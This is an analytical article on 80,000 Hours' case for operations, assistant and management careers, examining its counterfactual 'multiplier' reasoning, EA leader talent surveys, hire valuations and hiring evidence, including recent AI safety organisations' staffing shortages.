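# 80,000 Hours on the Impact of Operations and Support Work

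## The multiplier argument and its counterfactual reasoning

80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in a typical career, is a charity that began in October 2011 and advises people on how to do good with their working lives. It is part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to help others as much as possible. One of the charity's earliest ideas was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. According to 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs help people the most?*, hundreds of people have done this since 2011, some giving around 30% of their income.

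Since 2012, 80,000 Hours has also recommended support roles, such as assistant, operations and research management jobs, whose main effect comes through other people's work. People in these roles act as multipliers by raising the output of others, so the good they do grows with the value of the work they support. The case for such a role is stronger the more a person adds and the harder it would be to find someone else who could add as much.

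### From one assistant to a whole department

The argument first appeared in 80,000 Hours' *The high impact PA* (July 2012), a short post about personal assistants. It addresses a reader who has chosen a vital research topic, such as a cheap vaccine for HIV, and wants to join the field. The people who would benefit from the research don't need any particular person to do it, as long as someone does. So the reader could instead find the best researcher already working on the topic and take over their meetings, shopping, tax returns or even undergraduate teaching. The researcher can then spend each hour saved on research. Becoming a researcher looks worse by comparison, since a newcomer is very unlikely to become the best person in the best field and would need decades to get there.

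The post gives no example of anyone who had tried this, and it claims only that "at least some" of the saved time would go into research. Its figure of one hour saved for each hour the assistant works is generous. At that rate, a full-time assistant would save the researcher a full working week every week, and few researchers spend that long on errands.

Jess Whittlestone extended the argument from assistants to managers in 80,000 Hours' *Bringing it all together* (2013). Her main example was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finished a doctorate in genomics and turned down the usual research post to become a project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a small institute in Oxford. Managers like him raise funds, run events, recruit researchers and decide which projects come first. Whittlestone argued that a manager who raises the output of ten researchers by 15% each adds 150% of what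 one researcher produces, and so makes more difference than any one of them.

Operations work lets an organisation function, and includes finance, hiring, offices, events, legal compliance and internal systems. In March 2018, Benjamin Todd and Roman Duda's *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism* placed it among the highest-impact roles in the movement at the time. 80,000 Hours has since revised the article and retitled it *Operations management in high-impact organisations*. It draws on a survey of leaders and on input from 12 people who had done the work. Todd and Duda argue that the best operations staff build systems that spare everyone else a whole class of tasks, whereas an ordinary employee would do the tasks one at a time. They credit the operations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, with enabling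 its researchers to spend more than 95% of their working time on research.

In August 2020, 80,000 Hours' *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths*, a list compiled by asking six advisers which careers people undervalued, estimated that a highly talented personal assistant can make someone 10% more productive, or perhaps more. It likened this to having a tenth of that person's impact. The charity's 2021 review, *Become an executive assistant for someone doing especially high-impact work*, repeats the estimate in nearly the same words. Neither text gives a measurement behind the 10%, and the charity says the review is based on a "shallow investigation". The estimate also relies on equating extra time with extra output. An hour added at the end of the day is worth less than the average hour if a researcher thinks best in the first few, while removing errands that break up the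 day may be worth more than the minutes they took.

The reasoning has stayed much the same since. 80,000 Hours' *Research management* applies it to people who coordinate research. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* (2026) applies it to senior managers and operations staff in AI safety, where experts told the charity they needed applicants who could "multiply others' outputs".

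### What the next-best candidate does to the sum

According to the 2012 post, would-be researchers should ask whether it matters that they do the research or only that someone does. Would-be assistants can ask the same about their own job. If another applicant would have saved the researcher nearly as much time, most of the benefit would have happened anyway. Economists and effective altruists call the remainder counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the job about as well.

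Let V be the value of the work of the principal, the person whom the assistant supports. Let m be the fraction that this particular hire would add to it, and m0 the fraction that the next-best candidate would add. The good that comes from taking the job is then

(m − m0)V + S

where S is the spillover, the good that the next-best candidate does elsewhere once free to take another job. The applicant should compare the total with A, the good they would do in their own best alternative.

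Suppose, purely for illustration, that V is 100, the applicant would add 10%, the runner-up would add 6%, the spillover is 3, and the applicant's own alternative is worth 5. The direct gain is 4 and the total is 7, so the job is worth more than the alternative. Without the spillover, the job is worth only 4, and the alternative is better. The table adds two more cases.

| Who else would do the job | Direct gain | Spillover | Total | Compared with an alternative worth 5 |
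|---|---|---|---|---|
| A runner-up who would add 6% and finds other useful work | 4 | 3 | 7 | Better |
| A runner-up who would add 6% and finds no other useful work | 4 | 0 | 4 | Worse |
| A runner-up who would add 9% and finds other useful work | 1 | 3 | 4 | Worse |
| Nobody | 10 | 0 | 10 | Better |

The rule of thumb in 80,000 Hours' 2021 review, that making someone 10% more productive is like having a tenth of their impact, gives a value of 10 in every row. Because it leaves out m0, it is right only in the last row, where the post would otherwise stay empty. Whittlestone's figure of 150% leaves it out too. If the manager the institute would otherwise have hired could raise each researcher's output by 12%, the gain from hiring the better one is ten times 3%, or 30% of one researcher's output. A few paragraphs later, Whittlestone advises readers to look for an important job that they would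 do better than whoever would otherwise have it. That is the right test, but she doesn't apply it to her own figure.

Spillover is harder to estimate. Todd and Duda use it to argue that estimates of a hire's value to one organisation are too low because they ignore what the displaced candidate goes on to do. They have a point, since a strong runner-up makes the direct gain small but is also likely to do something useful elsewhere, so the two effects partly cancel. But in a field with few openings, the runner-up may end up in ordinary commercial work, in which case S is close to zero. The same analysis should apply to the applicant's own alternative, since the research post or charity position they pass up would also have had a runner-up.

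V, the value of the principal's work, may in practice matter more than anything else in the formula. If that work is worth 200 instead of 100, the direct gain doubles with no change in the assistant's skill. Assistants have unusual freedom to choose a principal whose work has a high V, because their skills carry over from one employer to another. But a famous principal probably also attracts better applicants, which raises m0. V can also be lower than it looks, and multiplying work of little value produces little. 80,000 Hours warned in 2020 that some non-technical jobs at AI companies might have only "a veneer of contributing to AI safety".

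These sums are useful for deciding which job to take, but not for dividing up the credit afterwards. Suppose a researcher produces 100 alone and 110 with an assistant. Output would fall by 10 without the assistant and by all 110 without the researcher, since the assistant would have nobody to assist. Each figure is correct for the person deciding whether to take part, but together they come to 120, more than the pair produced. Similarly, the manager and ten researchers in Whittlestone's department could between them claim the output of 13 researchers, when the department produced that of 11.5. Anyone who wants to add up the good done by a whole organisation has to split the joint result by some rule.

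### Why the runner-up might be much worse

Todd and Duda disagree with the common assumption that a competent office manager from the private sector could do operations work at a charity. If that assumption were right, m0 would be close to m, and people who care about the charity's aims should leave the job to others. Todd and Duda cite a 2017 survey in which leaders put a high value on recent hires even after allowing for replacements, and then try to explain why that might be.

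Part of their explanation is that skill varies a great deal. An excellent operations manager designs systems that still work when the organisation has grown several times over, and hires other good people to run them, while a good one keeps up with requests. Caitlin Elizondo of the Centre for Effective Altruism suggested to them that people with this ability often fail to notice it because, unlike academic ability, it isn't compared with that of their peers as they grow up. Effective altruism also had few people with operations skills, since it tends to attract researchers, philosophers and software engineers. Universities made the problem worse at institutes such as FHI by fixing salaries below what a company would pay for the same skills.

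The larger part concerns mission fit, meaning how far a candidate shares and understands the organisation's aims and ways of reasoning. Todd and Duda had found that staff with less interest in effective altruism were much more likely to leave, and finding and training a successor can take years. Less interested staff are also harder to promote into leadership or move into other roles. Operations work also involves many decisions that can't be reduced to a procedure, such as how much legal risk to run in a visa application or whether a professional accountant is worth the money. These decisions depend on how the organisation weighs thrift against speed, and someone who has absorbed its priorities can make them without asking.

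80,000 Hours accepts that outsiders can often handle accounting and legal advice, and that a role is generally easier to fill from outside if its steps are clear, if it is remote or temporary, or if the organisation is large and settled. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, regularly hires people with less attachment to the movement. Even so, several organisations had struggled to hire a good bookkeeper.

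This evidence comes mostly from people who did the work or hired for it, and who had a strong motive to think it took someone special. Some interviewees thought mission fit mattered less than 80,000 Hours did, although all of them found it useful. The reasoning also has a gap, because mission fit lowers m0 only if the next-best candidate lacks it. If an organisation rejects everyone who does not share its aims, the runner-up shares them too, and the two candidates differ only in skill. The argument was therefore strongest while committed applicants were few, and hiring records could show how long that lasted.

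Todd and Duda recommend that people who already share the movement's values choose roles by their comparative advantage relative to other members of the community. In their view, being good at research doesn't by itself mean that someone should do research. That person may be good by ordinary standards but weaker than others who want the same post, or strong at research but even stronger at operations. Suppose Ann would produce 10 in research and 9 in operations, while Ben would produce 8 in research and 3 in operations. Ann is better at both, but together they produce 17 if she runs operations and he does research, and only 13 if they do the reverse. In the formula, Ann's move to operations brings a direct gain of 6 over Ben and a spillover of 8 from Ben's research, against the 10 she gives up.

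The swap depends on Ben getting a research job, and few applicants know what people in Ben's position will do. The article advises applicants to judge their fit by the operations work they have already done, whether they think they would enjoy it, and the opinion of people who hire for several kinds of role and can compare applicants across them.

### Saving time and making projects possible

The multiplier described so far works by giving a researcher or a manager more time. In an interview published as *How the audacity to fix things without asking permission* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Tara Mac Aulay suggested that this leaves out much of what operations staff contribute. She had run operations at the Centre for Effective Altruism before becoming its chief executive. She objected to treating operations as a fixed ratio, such as one operations person for every three researchers. Good operations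 staff, she said, find and remove the obstacles that stop an organisation from doing "qualitatively different work".

Her clearest example is a grants programme. The centre built a mostly automated process, largely from online spreadsheets and email tools, to track, score and follow up applications. Staff used it to review about 700 applications. She thought that without it they might have managed 30, from people they already knew. This counterfactual is better than those usually given for the multiplier argument because it specifies what would have happened instead. But it is still her own estimate, and it only counts applications. The system's value depends on how many good grants were among the other 670, and on whether another operations manager would have built something similar.

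Mac Aulay's point adds a term to the formula, because a new project is not a percentage of what the principal was already doing. The new term is the value of the projects that this hire makes possible, minus the value of those that the runner-up would have made possible. For some hires, it could be larger than the value of all the time saved. Todd and Duda had already quoted such a case. Andrew Snyder-Beattie of FHI told them that a conference in Puerto Rico, which took a great deal of operational work, had probably done more for AI safety than any single piece of recent research. Some charities also have no researcher whose output could be multiplied. Wiblin gave the example of the Against Malaria Foundation, where he considered all of the work to be operations.

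Mac Aulay agreed with the article about mission fit, but her evidence is mixed. The centre once handed its financial work to a well-known professional services firm, with results she called "horrendous", and took it back. Later it successfully outsourced much of the bookkeeping, after its own staff had learned enough accounting to separate the figures regulators required from the ones managers needed. Outsiders could therefore do the work once insiders had defined it. She also complained that people from conventional backgrounds worried too much about full legal compliance, whereas her team would first ask what the consequences of non-compliance would be. A less sympathetic reader might see the outsiders' caution as an advantage.

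Tanya Singh, then executive assistant to FHI's director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was happier with the original picture. In Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Tanya Singh on ending the operations management bottleneck in effective altruism*, she said she was trying to be "a force multiplier" to Bostrom. His salary was easily covered, so donors could not buy more of his research, but a good assistant could free his time for it. She accepted that operations staff also prevent disasters and let an organisation grow, but she doubted that anyone could quantify the disasters prevented, because nobody knows what would have happened without the person watching for them.

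Singh asked for less mission fit than Mac Aulay did. She thought senior operations roles should go only to people who share the organisation's values, but some junior ones could go to people who just like a pleasant office and a finished to-do list. She also distinguished operations from administration, by which she meant repetitive dealings with a system the employee cannot change, such as a government department's forms. If she is right, m0 should be close to m in administration and well below it in designing systems.

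AI tools now do some of an assistant's routine work. Pally's *Do I need an executive assistant or AI*, a 2026 guide from a software vendor, lists both firms that supply human assistants and an AI assistant that connects to a user's email, messages and calendar. A vendor's guide is weak evidence of how well such tools work. But suppose that 4 of the 10 percentage points in the earlier example come from inbox and scheduling work that either candidate would do equally well. If software takes over that work, m falls from 10% to 6% and m0 from 6% to 2%. The human assistant then adds much less in total, but the gap between the candidates is still 4 points. The gap would shrink if the better candidate's advantage were in handling email. It could also widen, because a principal who expects only 2% from the runner-up may hire no one if the better candidate is unavailable. In that case m0 is zero and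 the better candidate's full 6% counts.

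## What leaders say they need and would pay

The people who hired someone are best placed to compare that person with the runner-up. 80,000 Hours has asked them several times what kinds of staff they need and how much money a recent hire is worth to them.

### The 2017 survey

In August 2017, 80,000 Hours surveyed people at the EA Leaders Forum, a meeting of senior figures in effective altruism, and emailed organisations that had not attended. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports the answers of 38 people, a response rate of 86%. Most were senior staff at 17 organisations, including GiveWell, FHI and the funder Open Philanthropy. Three worked for 80,000 Hours. The sample left out groups such as the Against Malaria Foundation, which people in the movement fund but did not found. One respondent, commenting on 80,000 Hours' announcement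 of the results, doubted that the group was representative of the movement's leaders.

Respondents chose from a list the kinds of talent their own organisation needed and the kinds effective altruism as a whole needed. For their own organisations, 20 chose generalist researchers, 15 management, 10 operations and 9 machine learning expertise. Another 10 chose administrators, assistants and office managers.

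Operations therefore tied with experts in mathematics and statistics, who also got 10. 80,000 Hours doesn't mention the tie in its 2018 article on operations. It set aside answers that it considered broad skills rather than roles, then listed the most cited roles as research, management, operations and administration.

Respondents chose operations or administration 20 times in total, as often as they chose generalist research. Combining the two fits the article, which treats assistants and office managers as operations staff. But the total counts anyone who chose both twice, so the 20 choices came from between 10 and 20 people. The research categories can also be combined, and generalist researchers, machine learning experts, mathematicians and economists total 46 choices.

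Choices from a list also don't show how many people leaders need or how hard those people are to hire. A leader who wants one operations manager and five researchers ticks each box once. The written comments are more direct. One leader wrote, "We desperately need top-notch operations people." 80,000 Hours added that many of the organisations could not hire as many good operations and administrative staff as they wanted.

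### What a recent hire is worth

80,000 Hours also asked leaders to think of a typical recent hire and say how large a payment would have made up for the loss if nobody could have hired that person for a further three years. For a senior hire, the mean answer was $7.6 million and the median $1.0 million. For a junior hire, the mean was $1.2 million and the median $250,000.

The median is the middle respondent's answer, so it stays the same however high the highest answer is, while a single very high answer can raise the mean a lot. Removing one outlier lowers the mean for senior hires from $7.6 million to $3.6 million, so that person, one of 24 respondents, must have given a figure of about $100 million. Even the lower mean is more than three times the median, because several other leaders gave figures above $10 million. The median is the better guide to what a typical leader thought. The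 mean would be the right figure for valuing all the hires together only if the few leaders with very high answers were correct.

These figures are averages across every type of role, so they don't show whether leaders valued operations directors as highly as research directors. When 80,000 Hours repeated the survey in 2018, the typical senior roles included both, along with chief executives, and the junior roles included events organisers, administrators and research assistants.

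To fill this gap, 80,000 Hours asked two managers the same question about operations staff alone. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had hired such staff at FHI, said an excellent one would be towards the high end of the survey's range, including the multimillion-dollar figures for senior hires. Kyle Scott of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports research on risks to humanity's survival, valued a good junior operations hire at $300,000 and a good senior one at $5 million. His junior figure is close to the survey's median for junior hires, and his senior figure is five times the median for senior hires.

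Both men managed operations staff, and Scott had started as a personal assistant at FHI. Their answers show that some people who hire for operations value operations staff as highly as other leaders value staff in general, but not that leaders as a whole do. Showing that would require answers from people who hire for both operations and research and have no particular attachment to either.

Snyder-Beattie gave one figure that doesn't depend on a hypothetical question. He said a typical project manager at FHI raised about $1 million a year in grants from research councils and trusts. But another project manager would have raised some of that money, and the funders would presumably have spent the rest on other research.

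80,000 Hours says the valuations already account for replaceability. This is doubtful because the question doesn't mention a replacement. A leader who imagined the role going unfilled would have given a much higher figure than one who imagined the runner-up taking it.

80,000 Hours itself later became more doubtful about the figures. In its *Recap* (2019), it judged that mistakes had probably inflated them, since most respondents seemed to have answered after a couple of minutes' thought. It also pointed out that some organisations could already raise all the money they could use. A leader in that position might turn down a very large donation to keep a junior colleague. The answer would then reflect how little the organisation needed money, and a donor could give to a poorer one instead.

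The question was also about people the organisation had already found, vetted and trained. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a hiring round that takes a month of senior staff time worth $100,000. In that case, someone already hired is worth $100,000 more than an equally able applicant. This gives good staff a reason to stay in their jobs, but it doesn't make a new applicant more valuable.

80,000 Hours argued, however, that it was at least possible for one hire to be worth millions of dollars. GiveWell had about 25 staff and directed around $100 million a year to charities. Someone who made its recommendations 3% better would add the equivalent of $9 million over three years, far more than their salary.

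Another of its arguments is weaker than it looks. Suppose each hire takes up $100,000 of a manager's time a year, and three candidates would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000. After subtracting the manager's time, the best candidate adds $50,000, the next $10,000 and the last nothing. 80,000 Hours finds it surprising that the best candidate is worth five times as much as the runner-up while producing only 36% more. But the difference between them is $40,000 before and after the subtraction, and that difference is what matters to someone deciding whether to take the job. Management costs change it only when they make the runner-up not worth hiring.

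80,000 Hours concluded that leaders really did value their recent hires very highly, but it advised readers not to rely on the numbers when choosing a career.

### Why not pay more?

If a good operations manager is worth millions, an organisation should be able to attract one by raising the salary. 80,000 Hours agrees that salaries should rise, and argues that operations staff should probably earn more than equally skilled colleagues in other roles because their jobs bring less recognition and are hard to fill. Its main explanation for why salaries haven't risen is that university pay is fixed, which applies to FHI but not to independent charities such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or the Centre for Effective Altruism.

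Leaders in the 2017 survey gave other reasons for not raising pay. Several said that paying newcomers more would be unfair to existing staff unless everyone got a rise. One estimated that raising salaries by 50% would increase hiring by only about 10% and total costs by about 30%. Another thought higher pay would do little because the most suitable candidates were also the most altruistic. A third leader said of qualified people, "They just don't really exist."

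An employer that values a new hire highly may still have good reason not to offer more money if it would have to raise everyone's pay. For a charity with ten staff on $80,000 each, a 50% rise for all of them would cost $400,000 a year, or $1.2 million over three years. If the rise brought in one extra person, the charity would lose heavily on a junior hire worth the median of $250,000 and lose a little on a senior hire worth the median of $1.0 million. At the mean of $3.6 million, it would gain a great deal. The objection therefore counts mainly against the highest valuations. Leaders who gave them and still didn't raise pay either doubted that money would attract anyone or didn't fully believe their own figures.

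Low pay may also have caused part of the shortage. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* argues that holding wages down generally produces labour shortages. It quotes the campaigner Dan Pallotta, who pointed out in 2013 that the median Stanford business graduate earned $400,000 at age 38, while the average head of an American medical charity with a budget above $5 million earned $232,000. If low pay did contribute, leaders who say operations staff are scarce may mean they are scarce at the salary on offer.

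Salaries have since gone up. 80,000 Hours (2026) advertised a London job running its headhunters' candidate database, at £112,000 to £130,000. Leaders still report shortages in similar roles, so low pay was probably not the whole explanation.

### The need for operations staff rises and falls

80,000 Hours repeated most of its questions in June 2018. In *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), 37 people each chose up to six kinds of talent they would need more of over the next five years. Operations now tied for first among the needs of their own organisations.

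| Kind of talent | Own organisation, 2017 | Own organisation, 2018 | Whole movement, 2017 | Whole movement, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10 | 20 | 13 | 21 |
| Management | 15 | 20 | 18 | 17 |
| Generalist researchers | 20 | 19 | 13 | 14 |
| Machine learning expertise | 9 | 11 | 14 | 19 |
| Administrators, assistants and office managers | 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Mathematics and statistics experts | 10 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
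| Government and policy experts | 6 | 7 | 23 | 23 |

80,000 Hours said the result was consistent with its article on operations. But the article had come out three months before the survey, and many respondents had probably read it, so it may have caused some of the increase. Administrators and assistants, whom the article discussed much less, were chosen slightly less often than before.

The median value leaders placed on a senior hire had tripled since 2017, to $3.0 million, and the median for a junior hire had risen to $450,000. 80,000 Hours nevertheless called the answers very similar to those of 2017. It had also changed the question, asking leaders to imagine a current colleague stopping work for three years, which may feel like a greater loss than never having found the person. 80,000 Hours warned that it did not have much confidence in the answers and that the previous year's results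 might have influenced them.

The 2018 survey is also relevant to mission fit. Leaders said the deciding factors in their hiring were most often general mental ability, good judgement and team fit (aside from shared values). Involvement in effective altruism was less often a deciding factor, perhaps because nearly all the serious candidates, including runners-up, were already involved.

In 2019, the Centre for Effective Altruism asked people invited to that year's forum the same question about talent, and 33 of the 56 replied. Adjusted for the number of respondents, the number of choices for operations across the two lists fell by 16 from 2018, the largest fall of any skill, and operations dropped to sixth place. The organisers thought the movement might have begun to close the gap. Leaders were still more likely to want operations staff for their own organisation than to think the movement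 as a whole was short of them, perhaps because each assumed that others had solved the problem. The other constraints they mentioned most often were a lack of managers and of time to train new people.

Anyone who began training for operations work because of the 2018 results would have started looking for a job after the stated need had fallen. Each survey had fewer than 40 respondents, and the mix of people changed every year, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise and fall was real. Later samples were no larger. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* had 25 respondents from the forum, and a shorter version for other organisations added seven.

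### What AI safety organisations say now

In its 2026 review of AI safety roles, 80,000 Hours cites two talent surveys, one of its own and one by a grantmaker. In both, organisations struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff, director of operations and senior programme manager. The review's text does not name the grantmaker or give a date, sample size or percentage for either survey.

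80,000 Hours' own survey is probably the one Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd carried out in 2025. *Survey results* (2025) summarises the answers of 38 people who run AI safety organisations. They had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Of these, only chiefs of staff do support work. The summary doesn't mention chief operating officers or directors of operations, and it gives no figures for any group. If this is the survey behind the review, 80,000 Hours has published much weaker evidence than the review's wording suggests.

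One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers were much harder to hire than researchers, because fewer people wanted the job. Another would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could stand in for the organisation's leaders on questions of strategy. In a recruitment notice, Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, similarly described two chief-of-staff posts and another senior generalist post as "at least as impactful" as its grantmaking roles. The comparison is useful because the funder hires for both kinds of work, though it also had a reason to promote the posts it was trying to fill.

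In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research, which trains new AI safety researchers. They described a different shortage, mainly of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so organisations turn away promising juniors even when they have the money to employ them. Demand was also growing for what MATS calls Amplifiers, people who support research, manage projects across organisations and turn technical work into action.

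The disagreement with 80,000 Hours may come largely from who answered and what they discussed. Someone running an organisation notices the lack of a chief of staff, and a research team leader the lack of supervisors. MATS also wanted to know how to prepare its trainees, most of whom want to do research. Teichman describes the result as a summary of impressions and "not a quantitative study", so it cannot show which shortage is worse.

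The two shortages also overlap. A senior researcher who spends half the week supervising others is acting as a multiplier, and a research manager can take over the parts of supervision that involve planning, motivation and deadlines. But neither a research manager nor a chief operating officer can replace a senior researcher's judgement about which experiments are worth running. If an organisation lacks that judgement, it can't take on many more junior researchers just by hiring more operations staff.

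Teichman's interviewees expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years, and to make judgement and dealing with people more important. That would favour senior support roles over junior ones. Teichman told a reader who asked that nobody had formally checked how well MATS' 2024 predictions had held up.

Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, explained in a February 2026 discussion, *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, that organisations may need more people without having the management capacity to absorb them. Leaders can therefore sincerely report a need and still have few jobs to offer. A shortage of management capacity strengthens the case for hiring good managers, who add capacity, but weakens the case for hiring a junior assistant, who also needs managing.

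Leaders are well placed to say where their own work is getting stuck, but their answers are much less informative about whether an applicant would do more good in operations than in research, because none of these surveys included that comparison. In 2019, 80,000 Hours drafted a better question but had not yet tested it. Leaders would imagine a new applicant who was as far ahead of the runner-up as their last hire had been, and say how much money, donated to any cause they chose, would be equally valuable. Their answers would measure the gap between the candidates directly and would not depend on whether their own organisation was short of funds. Leaders would still have to answer separately for operations and research.

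## What hiring records show about the shortage

If operations staff are scarce, hiring records should show few good applicants, jobs left open for months, or hires the employer had doubts about. Few organisations publish such records, so most of the evidence is what employers and applicants remember.

### Why operations left the priority list and came back

80,000 Hours lightly edited its 2018 operations article in 2020 and added a note calling it somewhat out of date. Partly because of the article, more people in effective altruism had become interested in operations. Organisations also seemed to find it easier to hire for these jobs from outside the community. Several recent hiring rounds had succeeded, fewer positions were open, and competition for them had grown. The charity still thought operations was a promising career path and expected some need to continue.

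The success of outsiders is a bigger problem for the original argument, which held that few of them could do the work well. In *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations*, written around the start of 2021, someone a year into an operations job thought this success should make readers more doubtful that operations staff need to share the movement's values. Many of the jobs required experience that hardly anyone in the movement had, such as several years of finance work at small charities. Only a few jobs opened each year for a community of more than 10,000 people, so the author strongly advised applicants to have other options. But the author still believed that employers often had too few qualified applicants who shared their values.

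Operations had once been a priority path, 80,000 Hours' term for the careers it considered most promising. The charity published a list of these paths in August 2018, *The highest impact career paths our research has identified so far*. Its announcement, *These are the world’s highest impact career paths according to our research*, lists operations management as one of ten entries, separate from other work in effective altruist organisations.

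By January 2022, operations was no longer on the list. A member of the charity's staff gave two reasons: the shortage had eased by early 2020, and the list already included work at effective altruist organisations, including operations. The second reason has nothing to do with scarcity, since the staff member also saw a big bottleneck in research jobs at those organisations but didn't want to list them separately either. The exact date of the removal is unclear, perhaps because 80,000 Hours did not always announce such changes. In a forum discussion, *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, it said its process for announcing them "isn't very systematic".

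80,000 Hours then returned operations to the list. It explained in *Which career paths are highest-impact?* that operations had become less of a bottleneck a few years earlier, but that the new focus on rapidly scaling new organisations had reversed this. It also moved earning to give down its rankings because funding had grown so much. Operations probably returned in early 2022, since 80,000 Hours released an audio version of the revised article on 6 March that year. It was certainly back by December 2023, when the prediction market *Which of these career paths will 80,000 Hours list as the highest-impact* included it among the 11 priority paths.

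In the revised article, 80,000 Hours dropped the 2020 note and wrote that funding growth in 2021 and 2022 meant organisations needed more talented operations people. It had removed operations after hiring rounds succeeded, but it brought operations back based on a forecast about growing organisations, without citing any failed rounds.

### The 2022 dispute

In January 2022, while operations was still off the list, an anonymous poster who worked in policy asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, whether the 2020 note was wrong. Senior people from at least three organisations had given the poster the impression that a lack of operations skills was holding back valuable projects, including some that nobody had been able to start.

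Abraham Rowe of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had hired operations staff both while operations was a priority path and afterwards, and had never seen a bottleneck. Around 2018, one job drew about 50 applications worth reading, and a typical round produced two or three highly skilled candidates. By 2022, Rowe regularly received more than 100 applications and saw about ten such candidates per round.

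Nobody else in the discussion gave application numbers. Rowe's are rough estimates for two employers, so some of the increase may reflect the second employer's reputation. But even the 2018 figures are hard to reconcile with a severe shortage, because an employer with one vacancy and two or three highly skilled applicants can fill the job and still have a strong runner-up.

A member of Open Philanthropy's hiring team had the opposite impression. In the previous year, people had asked this team member to recommend candidates for operations more often than for any other role. At least ten organisations and projects had recently suggested they were struggling to find skilled people who shared their aims. Open Philanthropy was also recruiting for nearly every operations function.

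Someone who had worked in operations for two years at CHAI, an AI safety research centre, used intuition to score the need for different roles from 0 (too many people) to 10 (a dire shortage). Personal assistants and chiefs of staff got 9, managers 8 and chief operating officers 7. Junior project managers got 5 because plenty of students were eager to help. The scorer first defined a 10 as a need that would justify a $50,000 hiring bonus, then reduced the bonus to $20,000.

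Participants suggested several reasons both sides could be right. Rowe's employers were fully remote, while most employers reporting trouble hiring seemed to want people in the San Francisco Bay Area. A remote employer can recruit almost anywhere, and its salaries go further outside expensive cities. Employers may also have set different standards for mission fit. Rethink Priorities also benefited from working on many causes, including animal welfare, where a large existing movement gives people practical experience.

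The two sides also meant different things by "operations". Some participants counted chiefs of staff, chief operating officers and even founders as operations staff, whereas Rowe meant the more junior jobs usually called operations. Rowe accepted that executives were much harder to find, but considered good junior staff fairly easy to hire, especially for an employer willing to train them.

Rowe later added a note, prompted by other people's impressions rather than new hiring data, conceding that unmet demand was probably higher than the original answer suggested. People who were having trouble hiring also had more reason to answer a question about a bottleneck. The proposed explanations overlap, since a senior job in San Francisco with a strict test of mission fit would be hard to fill for all three reasons. Nobody compared employers that differed in only one of these ways. The distinction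 between junior and senior jobs has held up best, because it recurs in most of the later evidence.

### Jobs that good candidates don't want

Also in 2022, an anonymous manager with about nine years' experience argued that employers were partly to blame for the shortage of senior operations staff. Organisations had approached the manager many times within a few months about jobs such as chief operating officer and head of operations, but the manager decided against applying for many of them.

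In some of the job descriptions, more than half the work was setting up routine processes. In others, the role was to free the existing leaders for strategic work, which the author took to mean doing the tasks those leaders disliked. This is the multiplier argument, and it put off an experienced manager whom employers were trying to recruit. One hiring manager more or less said that the author, if hired, would have no part in the biggest strategic decisions because the author was not technical. The author had also heard of employers treating committed effective altruists as the "wildcard" in a final round because they had never worked for an organisation in the movement.

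The author recommended that leaders work out which skills they lack before writing the advertisement, say plainly if the job includes basic tasks, and record the stage at which candidates drop out. Some readers objected that people need to understand an organisation's aims in detail before they can contribute much to its strategy. The author thought the underlying disagreement was about whether leaders who think too much alike are a bigger danger than leaders who can't agree, and one critic accepted that this was probably the crux.

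This is one person's account, and the repeated approaches also suggest that employers lacked applicants. If the account is right, capable people exist but avoid these jobs. Employers could then reduce the shortage by designing better jobs, which would be quicker than waiting for more people to train in operations. Someone willing to take such a job as it stands could still do a lot of good, since the runner-up would be weak.

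### Training places and job advertisements in AI safety

By 2026, the discussion had turned to AI safety and to generalists, who run programmes, teams or organisations rather than specialising in research. In April, Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that help people enter the field, counted more than 20 research fellowships, which they expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year. They counted about seven fellowships for other kinds of work, with around 300 fellows. They had a reason to emphasise this gap, because they were announcing the Generator Residency, a three-month training programme for 15 to 30 generalists.

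By these figures, fellowships train one generalist for every seven or eight researchers. But Kairos and Constellation also estimated that a few hundred people do non-research work in AI safety, compared with a few thousand researchers. If so, generalists' share of trainees is about the same as their share of the workforce, and the fellowship counts alone don't show that the field trains too few generalists.

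The research total is also uncertain. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published writing on hiring in the field, applies the same range to technical fellowships and estimates that governance fellowships train several hundred people a year. Kairos and Constellation give a more informative figure for fieldbuilders, who recruit and train people for the field and connect them with employers. They say the main programmes for fieldbuilders lead to only five to ten hires a year.

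The review's author had earlier analysed 3,654 AI safety and security jobs that appeared on 80,000 Hours' job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Research was tagged as a main required skill for 43% of the jobs, operations for 19% and management for 14%. The operations figure is probably too high because the tag also covered strategy until mid-2024, and a rough correction reduces it to 15%. Among 349 leadership jobs, 52% required management skills and only 9% required research skills.

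In total, 1,061 jobs, or 29%, had an operations or management tag, including 153 that had both. That is more than double the 11% to 13% of fellows who train for non-research work. This comparison is better evidence of a mismatch than the fellowship counts alone, but it is still rough because 148 of the management jobs also required research skills, and experienced managers don't necessarily need a fellowship to enter the field.

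Job advertisements show which roles employers want to fill, but not how hard those roles are to fill. Suppose employers advertise 100 office manager jobs and fill each within a month from several good candidates, while 20 chief of staff jobs stay open for a year. Counting advertisements would suggest that office managers are five times as sought after, even though chiefs of staff are the ones in short supply.

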